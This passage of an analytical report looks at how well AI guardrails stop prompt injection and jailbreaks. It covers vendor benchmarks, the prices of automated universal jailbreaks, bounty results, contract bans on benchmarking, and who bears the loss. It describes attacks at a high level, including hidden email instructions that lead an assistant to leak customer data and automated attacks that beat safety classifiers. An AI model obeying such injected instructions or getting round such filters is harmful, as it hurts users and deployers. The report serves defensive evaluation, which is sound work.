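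This is a far better record than that of any of the four filters, with few refusals. The improvement over Anthropic's previous system is less certain. Attackers had found 13 serious flaws in that system in 695,000 attempts. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 flaws on average, with a roughly 12% chance of one or none. Bounties can also miss flaws. Participants found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

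Anthropic's filters also target something easier to detect than prompt injection. Questions about nerve agents have a recognisable subject, and most customers never ask them. A request to book a call, send a file or notify a colleague is ordinary office business, and is an attack only if the wrong person wrote it. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that beat the filters weren't obviously harmful, so a filter could catch them only by blocking much more legitimate text. To succeed, Anthropic's attackers also had to get several questions past the filters with one strategy, whereas one obeyed email is enough to harm Maria.

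### The price of an attack

The best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although they still broke every system they tested. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold increase between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. Progress has been uneven. The institute later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

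Automated attacks can find jailbreaks cheaply for some models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own software. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The software mostly recombines known techniques, and FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker who learns from what works would find many more jailbreaks.

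These prices reflect all of a model's protections, not just its filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. If Sol itself refused so few and FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreak, the classifiers around it probably provided much of the protection, though the two tests used different attacks.

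The $14,000 figure also applies to only one set of tools. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first fully automated attack to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, apparently the earlier generation. The attack also beat OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. It had no access to confidence scores and learned only whether each attempt was blocked, so the objection about scores is much less reassuring. A run cost about $330 against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's.

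Those figures leave out months of research, and UK AISI says a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. Each run took more than 600,000 queries, from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures. The evidence shows that once someone has built a good automated attacker, running it costs less than hiring a security consultant for a day. It doesn't show a steady fall in prices, because there is no consistent series of them over time.

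Developers can use the same attacks to improve their filters. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found by hand and with software. Anthropic retrained a classifier after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The new version blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The 99% figure covers only that known technique, and Anthropic says full robustness is probably impossible.

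UK AISI mainly advises looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, since an attacker who needs hundreds of thousands of attempts should be easy to notice. This helps a developer that can ban accounts more than it helps Maria's publisher, because the printing firm has no account to ban and can send its next email from a new address.

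## Why does the same product score 6% in one test and 87% in another?

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 5.7% of attacks in one published test and 87.2% in another. Microsoft's Azure filters caught 27.9% and 83.9%. A different rival vendor ran each test, and each ranked its own product first. Neither vendor had to falsify anything to get these results, because they switched on different filters, sent different text and counted different things as attacks.

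### Two tests of the same filters

GuardionAI reports the low figures on its leaderboard, *Agent Security Benchmark*, and sells the top-ranked filter, ModernGuard. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report the high figures in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*. They work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, which sells DKnownAI Guard.

GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Li and colleagues counted an input as blocked if any of Amazon's content filters flagged it, including those for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. For Azure, they counted an input as blocked if Prompt Shields flagged it or any harmful-content score was above zero. Five of the eight public collections they sampled contain requests for harmful content, so a hateful request could count as blocked by Amazon even if it did not try to trick the model and the prompt-attack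 filter did not flag it.

GuardionAI's attacks were probably harder too. Some were conversations that began harmlessly and escalated over several turns, and others came from software that revised its attempts based on the response. A filter that scores one message at a time may not flag any message in an escalating conversation. Li and colleagues sent a fixed list of entries from public collections, which vendors may have used to train their filters.

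The thresholds also differed. GuardionAI set every product to medium or medium-high sensitivity. Li and colleagues used the strictest possible setting for Azure's content scores but counted Lakera's alarms only at its two most confident levels, and they don't say how sensitive Amazon's filters were. In July 2026, NeuralTrust, another vendor, tested Amazon's filter at different thresholds on 21,600 prompts, half of them jailbreaks. The filter caught 44.8% of the jailbreaks when it blocked only on high confidence, 67.0% on medium and 74.1% on low.

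The threshold alone probably doesn't explain GuardionAI's 5.7%, since even the least sensitive setting caught 44.8%. In NeuralTrust's results, the type of attack made a bigger difference than the threshold. At the most sensitive setting, Amazon's filter caught 98% of attempts to extract a system prompt but only 40% of the type it caught least often.

Amazon's recall and false positive rate were both higher in Li and colleagues' test than in GuardionAI's. The false positive rate was 10.2% compared with 0.3%, probably in part because Li and colleagues used harmless inputs that were easy to mistake for attacks. Neither team ran its prompts under the other's settings, so the results don't show how much of the gap each difference explains.

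### What the two rankings rest on

Li and colleagues drew 1,018 entries from collections whose makers had labelled every entry as malicious or harmful. They reviewed the labels by hand and judged 166 of the entries harmless. DKnownAI Guard let through 150 of these and Amazon's filter let through 149, so DKnownAI ranks first on harmless inputs by a single entry. With only 166 entries, a product that lets through 150 could have a true rate anywhere from about 85% to 94%, and all four products scored within that range.

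The relabelling raises another doubt. The annotators worked on behalf of a company whose filter also decides what is harmful, and they may have shared its standards. Li and colleagues list the relabelling before the product runs, though, so the annotators probably didn't know which labels would help the company's product. DKnownAI's lead on attacks is also narrow, at 822 of 852 against 812 for Lakera. Lakera's default setting is stricter than the one tested and would have caught at least as many attacks, probably with more false positives.

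GuardionAI's ranking has a different weakness. It uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. GuardionAI's published rates imply that attacks made up nearly 60% of its inputs. On these inputs, ModernGuard came first with an F1 of 86.3%, although it wrongly blocked 16.3% of the harmless ones. Amazon's filter came last of four with an F1 of 10.8%.

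The ranking changes on more ordinary traffic. If a million prompts include 100 attacks, then at the same rates ModernGuard catches 85 attacks and blocks about 163,000 harmless prompts, while Amazon's filter catches 6 attacks and blocks about 3,000 harmless prompts. Their F1 scores fall to about 0.1% and 0.4%, and Amazon moves from last place to first. This is a reason to distrust the ranking, but it isn't a reason to buy Amazon's filter, which would still miss 94 of the 100 attacks.

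### Five vendors, five winners

At least three other vendors have published comparisons, including NeuralTrust, Alice and Constellation Network. Alice's test used more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages (Johnston, 2025, *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary*). Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluated a product made by their employer, Constellation Network, on 16 public collections. Where a cell has two figures, the first is recall and the second is the false positive rate.

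| Who ran the test | Ranked first | Winner | Amazon | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI | Its own ModernGuard | 84.6%, 16.3% | 5.7%, 0.3% | 27.9%, 2.4% |
| Beijing Caizhi Tech | Its own DKnownAI Guard | 96.5%, 9.6% | 87.2%, 10.2% | 83.9%, 14.5% |
| NeuralTrust (jailbreaks) | Its own detector | 92.0%, 2.3% | 74.1%, 0.0% | 33.0%, 0.0% |
| Alice | Its own model | 82.6%, 5.4% | 46.3%, 9.8% | 27.3%, 2.8% |
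| Constellation Network | Its own Gate AI, on 8 of 16 collections | 95.4%, 1.0% | — | — |

A vendor can win honestly by testing the kinds of attack it trained its filter to catch, and a vendor whose product loses has little reason to publish. NeuralTrust concedes that it had an advantage because it built its test around its own categories of attack. Its 99.8% detection rate for indirect injection needs even more caution, because it measured that rate on held-out examples from the collection it used for training. On the few examples that involved web pages read by browser agents, the rate was 81%.

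NeuralTrust also says that it beat Amazon by 18 percentage points and Azure by 59 "at matched false-positive rates", but its own figures show that the rates differed. NeuralTrust's detector wrongly blocked about 250 of the 10,800 harmless prompts, while Amazon's and Azure's each blocked no more than about five. At these rates, in a million prompts that included 100 attacks, NeuralTrust's detector would catch 18 more attacks than Amazon's and block over 22,000 more harmless prompts.

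Goehausen and Sousa took more care with thresholds, choosing a single one for all 16 collections. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) points out that some vendors tune a separate threshold for each collection. A customer's real traffic has no labels to tune on. But Goehausen and Sousa trained Gate on four-fifths of the pooled data and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every part. Instead of running the rival products, they copied scores from earlier publications, some of which covered older versions.

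Gate's training data therefore matched the test collections more closely than that of many of its rivals. This probably helped only a little overall, since Gate's F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.6% when the team left each collection out of training in turn. For the direct comparison with Lakera, however, the team reset Gate's threshold for individual collections using the same data they then scored it on. They acknowledge that this slightly overstates Gate's result.

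### Can Lakera's false positive rate be both 0.1% and 12%?

In autumn 2025 Lakera advertised false positive rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%". Constellation contrasts this with published rates of 12.4% and 17.4% on two sets of harmless prompts. Constellation attributes Lakera's figure to an internal benchmark, but Lakera's announcement mentions that benchmark only for content moderation. According to the announcement, Lakera reaches the low rates by tuning its detection models on each customer's data. Constellation is still right that a new customer shouldn't expect such low rates on the first day.

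Li and Liu (2024) report the 12.4% in *InjecGuard*. They had a language model write 339 harmless prompts, each containing one to three words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". Lakera's filter wrongly flagged 42 of them. That was a good result compared with Meta's PromptGuard, which flagged 99%, and about the same as Li and Liu's own filter, which flagged 43.

Both figures can be true because few harmless prompts resemble attacks. Suppose 1% of a customer's harmless prompts do, and Lakera wrongly blocks 12.4% of those and none of the others. Its overall false positive rate is then 0.12%, within the advertised range. The publisher's rate could be much higher, since authors often ask Maria to ignore the previous draft.

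The 17.4% comes from WildGuard, a broader collection of harmless prompts, including some that only look unsafe. Li and Liu published that figure in 2024 too, before Lakera advertised its tuning. The Lakera results that Goehausen and Sousa collected vary even more, from 0.7% on one public collection to 29.5% on another.

### Tests by organisations that sell no guardrails

Palit and Woods tested seven tools at the University of Edinburgh, using 379 malicious prompts and 121 harmless ones (*Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, 2025). They ran each prompt alone, then again with the instructions of the application it targeted. Adding the instructions raised Lakera's recall from 50% to 71% and its false positive rate from 5.7% to 14.0%. The product and the prompts were the same, so a customer's score depends partly on how much surrounding text the customer's software passes to the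 filter.

*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) reports a larger test by the consultancy ML6, on about 80,000 Dutch prompts. Amazon's recall was 32.7%, Azure's 63.8%, Cisco's 84.3% and Google's 84.6%. On GuardionAI's leaderboard, Google's recall was only 10.7%. Cisco had the best F1 score in ML6's test because it wrongly blocked 8.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 15.5% for Google. Sendín's biography mentions collaborations with Cisco, so ML6 is not a fully disinterested tester, though this doesn't invalidate the result.

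The choice of filters probably accounts for a large part of the range in Azure's scores. GuardionAI, NeuralTrust, and Palit and Woods used Prompt Shields alone and measured recall between 28% and 48%. With Azure's content filters added, ML6 measured 64% and Li and colleagues measured 84%. The tests also used different prompts.

The highest scores come from Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, in which Amazon's, Azure's and Google's guardrails each blocked 95% to 97% of attacks that Promptfoo generated. Wavestone placed a language model between an input filter and an output filter, so an attack had to get past both filters, and the model may also have refused it. In a separate test with default settings, Wavestone found that LLM Guard let every malicious prompt through. Palit and Woods had found that it caught about 60% and named it one of the two best tools overall.

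*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes tests closer to Maria's problem. In 2025 Mozilla.ai, which makes free software for running other developers' guardrails, ran ten open detection models on instructions hidden in documents. One test used 11,250 attacks in emails and the other used 22,550 in tables of data, with the same 11,248 harmless prompts in both. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

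| Model | Recall, emails | F1, emails | Recall, tables | F1, tables | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 0.86 | 94% | 0.91 | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 0.87 | 2% | 0.03 | about 6% |
| Deepset | 100% | 0.78 | 100% | 0.87 | about 56% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 58% | 0.63 | 4% | 0.07 | about 25% |

Sentinel had the best F1 on emails but caught almost none of the attacks in tables. Anyone who chose it for its email score and then used it on spreadsheets would have had little protection. PIGuard's recall was slightly lower on tables than on emails, but its F1 was higher because the table test had twice as many attacks for the same number of harmless prompts.

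Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was effective and permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. That seems generous, even considering that some of the harmless prompts, which were sampled from WildGuard's data, look unsafe, because PIGuard flagged about a quarter of them. The prompts were all written for a chatbot, so the test doesn't show how often any of these models would block harmless emails or tables, which make up most of what Maria's assistant reads.

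The same study found that a model's overall score can stay the same between runs even when its individual decisions change. Mozilla.ai asked a general-purpose judging model, FlowJudge, to find faulty tool calls among 13,054 examples, and ran it three times with the same instructions. Its F1 was 0.5 each time, but the runs often disagreed about individual calls. Each pair of runs had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 or 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

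Other outside tests avoid some of these problems. *BELLS-O* (2026) covers 33 systems from 17 developers, has no guardrail vendor among its authors, and ranks systems separately on detecting prompt attacks and detecting harmful content. Separate rankings would have prevented the main confusion between GuardionAI's figures and DKnownAI's. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built another benchmark, GuardBench, from 40 collections. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that IBM's models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench. The test was independent, but IBM publicised it after winning.

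### What makes two scores comparable

No common standard exists for testing guardrail models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ran its test in partnership with Nvidia, whose models were among those compared. It published every instruction it gave the models, so others can check whether the wording favoured any of them. It also gave its three collections of prompts equal weight. Otherwise one collection, with 70% of the 7,232 prompts, would have largely decided the ranking.

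Mozilla.ai enforces a stricter rule in its software. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of the documentation, treats two scores as comparable only if five things match:

- the version of the test set;
- the rule for turning labels and verdicts into "attack" or "harmless";
- the metric;
- the way the tester chose the threshold;
- the software that ran the test.

The software ranks scores together only if all five match. GuardionAI's 5.7% and DKnownAI's 87.2% match only on the metric. The software can also record whether a model was trained on the test data, and it shows a missing result as a blank instead of a zero.

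Anyone who publishes a score should also report which filters were on, the product version and date, and the text the tester sent, including whether it contained the system prompt or earlier turns. They should give the number of attacks and harmless inputs, the source of the harmless inputs, and the number of attempts if the attacker could revise an attack. Most of this would fit in a short paragraph, and none of it requires a vendor to reveal how its filter works.

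A deployer can meet these conditions without waiting for a standard. Maria's publisher could run two or three filters over the same month of its own email, with the same planted attacks, and compare how many attacks each catches when all are set to wrongly block the same number of legitimate emails. The results would apply only to that publisher, which is all it needs, but its contracts with the vendors might forbid it to publish them.

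## What do sellers gain, and what keeps outsiders from checking their claims?

Most people who publish figures about guardrails also sell something that the figures help promote. The figures may still be right, and some of the people with the strongest commercial motives have found real weaknesses. But buyers can seldom check the figures, and some sellers' contracts forbid customers from publishing comparisons or even running them.

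### Who profits from a published weakness

Companies that sell an alternative can use published attacks on existing defences as cheap advertising. Shortly after Nasr, Carlini and colleagues released their attacks on 12 defences, Vissers, who works for Blue41, a security start-up that promotes a different approach, listed products from Meta, Palo Alto Networks and Google in *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* and wrote that they "all fail". In *Lessons from the Blue41 x OWASP workshop on breaking AI guardrails*, his colleague Van hamme described a training session in which participants built guardrails to protect secrets, then attacked one another's and extracted every secret within 40 minutes.

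The workshop is weak evidence about commercial products, because the participants had built the guardrails themselves, and Van hamme concedes that guardrails "absolutely raise the bar". The study that Vissers cited is much stronger evidence, and his motive for citing it doesn't change what it found. But he simplified its findings, since Google's Model Armor had made attacks somewhat less successful.

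A company can also publish tests that create demand for its own filter. TechIntelPro's *Lakera Launches Open-Source Security Benchmark for AI Agents* (2025) reports that Lakera and Check Point released the backbone breaker benchmark, a free test of the models inside agents, in October 2025 with help from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. Lakera sells a filter to protect such models, so a weak score gives customers a reason to buy one. The first results, reported in Datacentre Solutions' *New AI security benchmark*, cover 31 models but no guardrails.

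The commercial motive seems to have done little harm in this case. The benchmark is open source, so a developer that doubts its score can rerun the test. One of the main findings was that models with better reasoning tend to be more secure, which is a reason to buy a better model before a filter.

Free tools can lead customers to paid ones. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a product that finds a customer's AI applications and detects and blocks malicious requests to them. It has made the search for applications free for everyone. Customers who use it get a list of their unprotected applications, and Cloudflare sells the protection. The list is useful whichever product they buy, because they can't protect applications they don't know about. But it doesn't show how much harm an attack on each application could do, and some may not need a guardrail.

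Developers pay some of the people who attack their models. Anthropic did so to test its second-generation classifiers, then published the results itself. Paid testers do find real flaws, including the one serious flaw found in that test, and people who earn a bounty for each flaw have a strong incentive to search thoroughly. However, the developer chooses the questions, the length of the test and the size of the prize. Anthropic's programme also missed a universal jailbreak that outside experts found.

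A tester who earns a fixed fee for a report has less reason to look hard for flaws, and may want to be hired again. Working for free only partly solves this. METR assessed Opus 5.5 unpaid but still depended on Anthropic for access to the model.

A developer can also buy a company that tests its models. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, whose test of GPT-5.2 had shown how vulnerable the model was in conversations of several turns. Employees who found a similar weakness in the next model would need OpenAI's agreement to publish it. But the purchase also lets OpenAI fix what its own staff find before it releases a model. And as long as the tool remains open source, outsiders can run it and publish the results.

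### Paying for quality that nobody can see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, and he named the problem after "lemons", the American word for bad ones.

Suppose half of all guardrails are good. A good one is worth $100,000 a year to a customer and costs $70,000 a year to provide. A bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. The good vendors lose money at that price and leave the market. Once customers realise only bad guardrails remain, they will pay at most $20,000. Customers would have paid enough to keep the good vendors in business if those vendors could have proved their products were better. With these numbers, the good vendors can survive without such proof only if customers believe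 at least five-eighths of guardrails are good.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied this argument to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that buyers have no reason to pay extra for protection they can't assess, so vendors have little reason to provide it. Schneier made a similar argument in *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007), using encrypted memory sticks as his example.

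Guardrail prices are consistent with this argument. Microsoft's Prompt Shields costs nearly five times as much per check as Amazon's filter for prompt attacks, yet Amazon's filters caught more attacks in three of the four vendor-run tests that covered both. Those tests had serious flaws, and in one of them Amazon's filters also blocked far more harmless prompts than Microsoft's. Still, the results are no evidence that a higher price buys better detection.

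Unlike Akerlof's sellers, guardrail vendors may not know how good their own products are. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had near-zero attack success rates in their designers' own tests, and there is no reason to think the designers were lying. In *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008), Ian Grigg argued that often neither buyers nor sellers of security know how good a product is, and that buyers then tend to copy one another. If that is true of guardrails, honest vendors alone wouldn't fix the market, because somebody would still have to run better tests.

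### What a quiet year proves

Customers might hope to learn from experience instead. Suppose Maria's publisher buys a guardrail and has no incidents for a year. The guardrail either blocks 90% of attacks or does nothing, and the publisher initially thinks these are equally likely. Five malicious emails reach the assistant during the year. Without a guardrail, each would have a 2% chance of success, because the model itself resists most attacks.

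With the useless guardrail, the chance of a quiet year is 0.98^5, or about 90%. With the good one, each attack has only a 0.2% chance of success, so the chance is 0.998^5, or about 99%. After a quiet year, the publisher should therefore raise its confidence that the guardrail works only from 50% to

0.990 / (0.990 + 0.904) ≈ 52%

At this rate the publisher would need about 24 years without an incident to become 90% confident, and that assumes it notices every successful attack. Maria would probably notice a strange booking in her diary, but an email that made the assistant leak a contract might leave no obvious sign.

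A company that attracts many attacks can learn much faster whether its guardrail works. If 500 malicious emails arrived in a year, the useless guardrail would have almost no chance of a quiet year, while the good one would have about a 37% chance. Large companies with good logs could therefore judge their guardrails far better than small ones, but small companies can benefit only if the large ones share their results.

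The number of blocks on a vendor's dashboard is also poor evidence that a guardrail works, because nearly all of them can be mistakes when attacks are rare. A customer who doesn't read the blocked prompts could think the product had stopped thousands of attacks.

### Contracts that forbid comparison

Software companies restricted published tests of their products long before language models existed. Programmers call such a restriction a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmarks without its permission.

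Mindgard, a security testing company that grew out of research at Lancaster University, criticises other vendors' tests while restricting tests of its own software. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), by Mindgard researchers, reports weaknesses in six guardrails, including products from Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. On 28 May 2026 the company launched GuardBuster, a service that tests other companies' guardrails inside the customer's systems. In the announcement, Mindgard (2026) criticised "vendor-influenced testing" and called for independent validation. On its product page, *GuardBuster*, Mindgard promises to help customers "hold vendors accountable when controls fall short".

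Eleven weeks before the launch, Mindgard updated the licence for software that customers install themselves. Its *End User License Agreement* (2026) forbids customers to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking" of the software or to test it for vulnerabilities. If a customer breaks these rules, Mindgard can end the contract immediately, and the customer's liability for the breach is unlimited.

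Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), which covers its hosted service, requires customers to get Mindgard's consent before showing any test result, or even a summary, to a third party, though its restrictions don't include a ban on benchmarking. The exceptions are disclosures that the law requires and those needed for repairs, as long as the recipient keeps the results confidential. If Mindgard sells GuardBuster on these terms, Maria's publisher could show its guardrail vendor which attacks got through so the vendor could fix the problem, but it couldn't warn another publisher about those attacks without Mindgard's consent.

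Mindgard is right that vendors' benchmarks can mislead, and testing a customer's actual installation against adaptive attacks gives better evidence than most buyers have. Mindgard also has a good reason to restrict some results, since a detailed report could help someone attack another customer, but that doesn't justify stopping customers from measuring how many flaws Mindgard's software finds.

Other companies' terms range from similar bans to open permission. The table compares the *Terms of Service* (2026) of White Circle, which filters model inputs and outputs, with Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025), Check Point's *Terms of Service* for cloud services and the service terms of AWS (2026). Its Google entry is a clause about Cloud Spanner, a database service, as quoted in the forum discussion *DeWitt Clause*.

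| Company | May customers run a comparison? | May they publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, installed software | No | No |
| White Circle | Not with competing or related products | No |
| Palo Alto Networks | No ban | No |
| Check Point, cloud services | No ban | No ban |
| AWS | Yes | Yes, with conditions |
| Google, Cloud Spanner | Yes | With Google's written consent and other conditions |

White Circle's terms could prevent Maria's publisher from running the comparison that would help it most, a test of several filters on its own email. The terms forbid customers to use the service or its responses for "benchmarking or competitive analysis" involving competing or related products. A court might not apply this to a small customer that is only choosing a filter, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise the publisher to ask White Circle first. White Circle's direct competitors need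 its consent to use the service at all.

Under its February 2025 licence, Palo Alto Networks lets customers run tests but forbids them to publish "any benchmark, performance or comparison tests", including tests run by a contractor. Its *End User Agreement for the Internet2 NET+ Program* (2019) already contained almost identical wording. The company's *Legal Document Archive* lists no replaced licence newer than June 2022, so the February 2025 licence is probably still in force. That licence covers the company's products in general, so it presumably applies to Prisma AIRS, its AI security line.

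Check Point doesn't mention benchmarking in the cloud terms that cover its AI Application Security service, or in the restrictions in its firewall agreement, the *Software License Agreement & Hardware Warranty*. Customers therefore seem free to publish tests, although the cloud terms forbid using a service "for the benefit of third parties", and a lawyer might worry that this could include publishing tests.

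AWS lets anyone test its services and publish the results on two conditions. The tester must disclose everything needed to repeat the test, and must let AWS test the tester's own products and publish those results, even if the tester's contracts forbid it. Hacklines compares this to copyleft, a type of software licence that requires people who build on shared code to share their own work. A vendor that restricts tests of its own guardrail can't enforce those restrictions against AWS once it tests Amazon's guardrail. Maria's publisher has no guardrail to protect, so it would only have to share its method.

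Google's Cloud Spanner clause has similar conditions but also requires Google's written consent before publication. The clause may have changed since the forum discussion, and it doesn't establish what rules apply to Model Armor.

### Are the bans justified?

Vendors have good reason to fear bad tests. Amazon's filters did far worse in one rival's test than in another's, and a buyer who saw only the lower figure could easily be misled. But AWS's own rule addresses this better than a ban does, because when testers have to disclose their settings and prompts, the vendor can find mistakes and publish a correction. A ban suppresses careful tests along with careless ones and leaves buyers with the vendor's own figures.

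Bans on publishing reviews or test results aren't always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using a notice that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The court found the wording deceptive, so the decision doesn't invalidate every such clause. The *End User License Agreement* (2025) of Trellix, which took over McAfee's corporate business, still requires written permission to publish benchmarks. Few customers would risk a lawsuit to test such a clause, so it can deter them even if a court would reject it.

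The best public evidence mostly concerns products that outsiders can test without the seller's permission. Of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked, three are free to download and the fourth belongs to Google, whose staff took part in the study. Mozilla.ai has published results for open detection models, but its documentation page *Lakera Guard* lists none for that proprietary product. Contracts are probably only part of the reason for this gap in the evidence, since open models are also cheaper and easier to test.

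### Who could run a trusted test?

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, already has much of what independent testing would require. Its AILuminate benchmark uses more than 24,000 test prompts per language to grade the safety of AI systems. Companies can practise on some versions, but only MLCommons can produce an official grade. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, or to compare official ones across different versions or languages. These rules prevent a company from advertising its best score from practice runs, but they also stop a critic from publishing the results of an unofficial test. AILuminate grades whole systems, so it wouldn't give a buyer the recall and false positive rate of a separate guardrail.

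Commercial laboratories have long tested antivirus software and firewalls, but their tests don't always measure what a guardrail buyer needs to know. B2B Knowhow promotes a report on Palo Alto's firewalls by one such laboratory, Miercom, as "independent" and "objective". Under the heading of AI security performance, Miercom found that one firewall handled from two to more than eight times as much traffic as a rival's in tests that replayed the use of AI services such as Perplexity and Grok. That result measures the firewall's speed, not its ability to block prompt injections.

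Laboratories also face legal risks. In 2017 CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs, a testing company, from publishing results for its Falcon software. The judge refused, and NSS published. The companies settled in 2019, and NSS withdrew the results, acknowledging that they were inaccurate and that it hadn't configured the product properly. NSS closed in 2020 and blamed the pandemic. The case supports vendors' complaints about bad tests, but it also shows that testers may need money to defend their work in court.

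Funding such a laboratory is also difficult. If vendors pay, the laboratory has a reason to keep them happy. If buyers pay, each would rather read the published results for free than help fund the test. A large customer could instead demand an independent test, and the right to publish the results, before signing a contract.

Academics, including Wang and colleagues and Palit and Woods, have done much of the public work on guardrails. Another study, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), benchmarked several guardrails against attacks written into prompts. Researchers doing such studies don't need to please customers, but a vendor may have changed its product by the time a paper about it appears.

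Governments have the money and legal standing to do this regularly. But the attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute has published target developers' own protections, and the European Commission's GuardBench is a fixed collection of prompts. Neither gives Maria's publisher an up-to-date comparison of how well the products it might buy resist an attacker who adapts.

### False accuracy claims and the law

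Regulators can act against a false claim before buyers discover it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive commercial claims and has applied it to claims about the accuracy of AI products.

The FTC's closest case on accuracy concerned Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the company had built the detector to classify academic writing, and an independent test on general text found it 53% accurate. Workado settled, and the final order bars it from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep.

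In an earlier case, in 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to organisations, many of them schools, of overstating the scanners' ability to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. Evolv settled, agreed not to make unsupported claims about its scanners, and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The dispute involved missed threats and false alarms, which are also the two ways a guardrail fails.

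No known public FTC case has concerned a guardrail. A vendor that advertised 98% detection based on one favourable test set might be in much the same position as Workado if its customers used the product on very different text. But the FTC would find the case harder to prove. Investigators can establish whether a person or a program wrote an essay and compare that with the detector's result. Guardrail testers, however, disagree about which prompts are attacks, so a vendor could defend its figure by pointing to a different definition.

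## What do the contracts say about who bears the loss?

The standard terms of vendors and cloud companies leave most of the loss from a successful prompt attack with the deployer. Sellers generally promise that a product will match its description, not that it will stop attacks, and they limit what they pay if they break that promise. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but small ones usually have to accept the standard ones.

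Suppose Maria's publisher connects her assistant to its customer database. The assistant follows a hidden instruction in an email and sends a stranger the names, addresses and orders of 50,000 readers. The publisher had paid a testing vendor $100,000 that year, and the vendor's latest report listed no serious weaknesses. It had also bought a guardrail, which failed to block the email. The leak costs the publisher $2 million: $500,000 for investigators, lawyers and letters to readers, $300,000 in compensation, and $1.2 million in lost sales. These amounts are hypothetical, but the terms below come from real contracts.

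### What a clean test report is worth

Mindgard warrants that software customers install themselves will match its specifications in all material respects for the first 90 days. If it doesn't, Mindgard must make reasonable efforts to fix it. If Mindgard hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days, the customer can cancel and get a partial refund. The warranty excludes defects caused by the customer's inputs, which the licence defines as the AI models submitted for testing. A customer who breaks the ban on benchmarking also loses the warranty.

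A test that missed a weakness would breach this warranty only if the specifications promised that the software would find it. Mindgard also declines to guarantee that its results are accurate, complete or reliable, and makes the customer responsible for judging whether they suit the customer's needs.

If the publisher sued anyway, the contract would limit what it could recover. Mindgard excludes liability for any loss that comes from relying on its results, even if Mindgard was negligent. It also excludes lost business, damage to reputation, and lost or corrupted data. For most other claims, it caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The publisher could therefore recover at most $100,000, or 5% of its loss, perhaps for repairs to a computer system that the software had damaged. It would recover nothing for having trusted the clean report. These limits don't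 protect a vendor that commits fraud, for example by inventing test results.

Mindgard's terms for its hosted service are different, but the outcome is much the same. Mindgard promises to use reasonable commercial efforts. If it breaks that promise, the only remedy is to perform the service again, so the publisher would get a second test after the leak. Liability is again capped at 12 months' fees, or $500 for a free trial.

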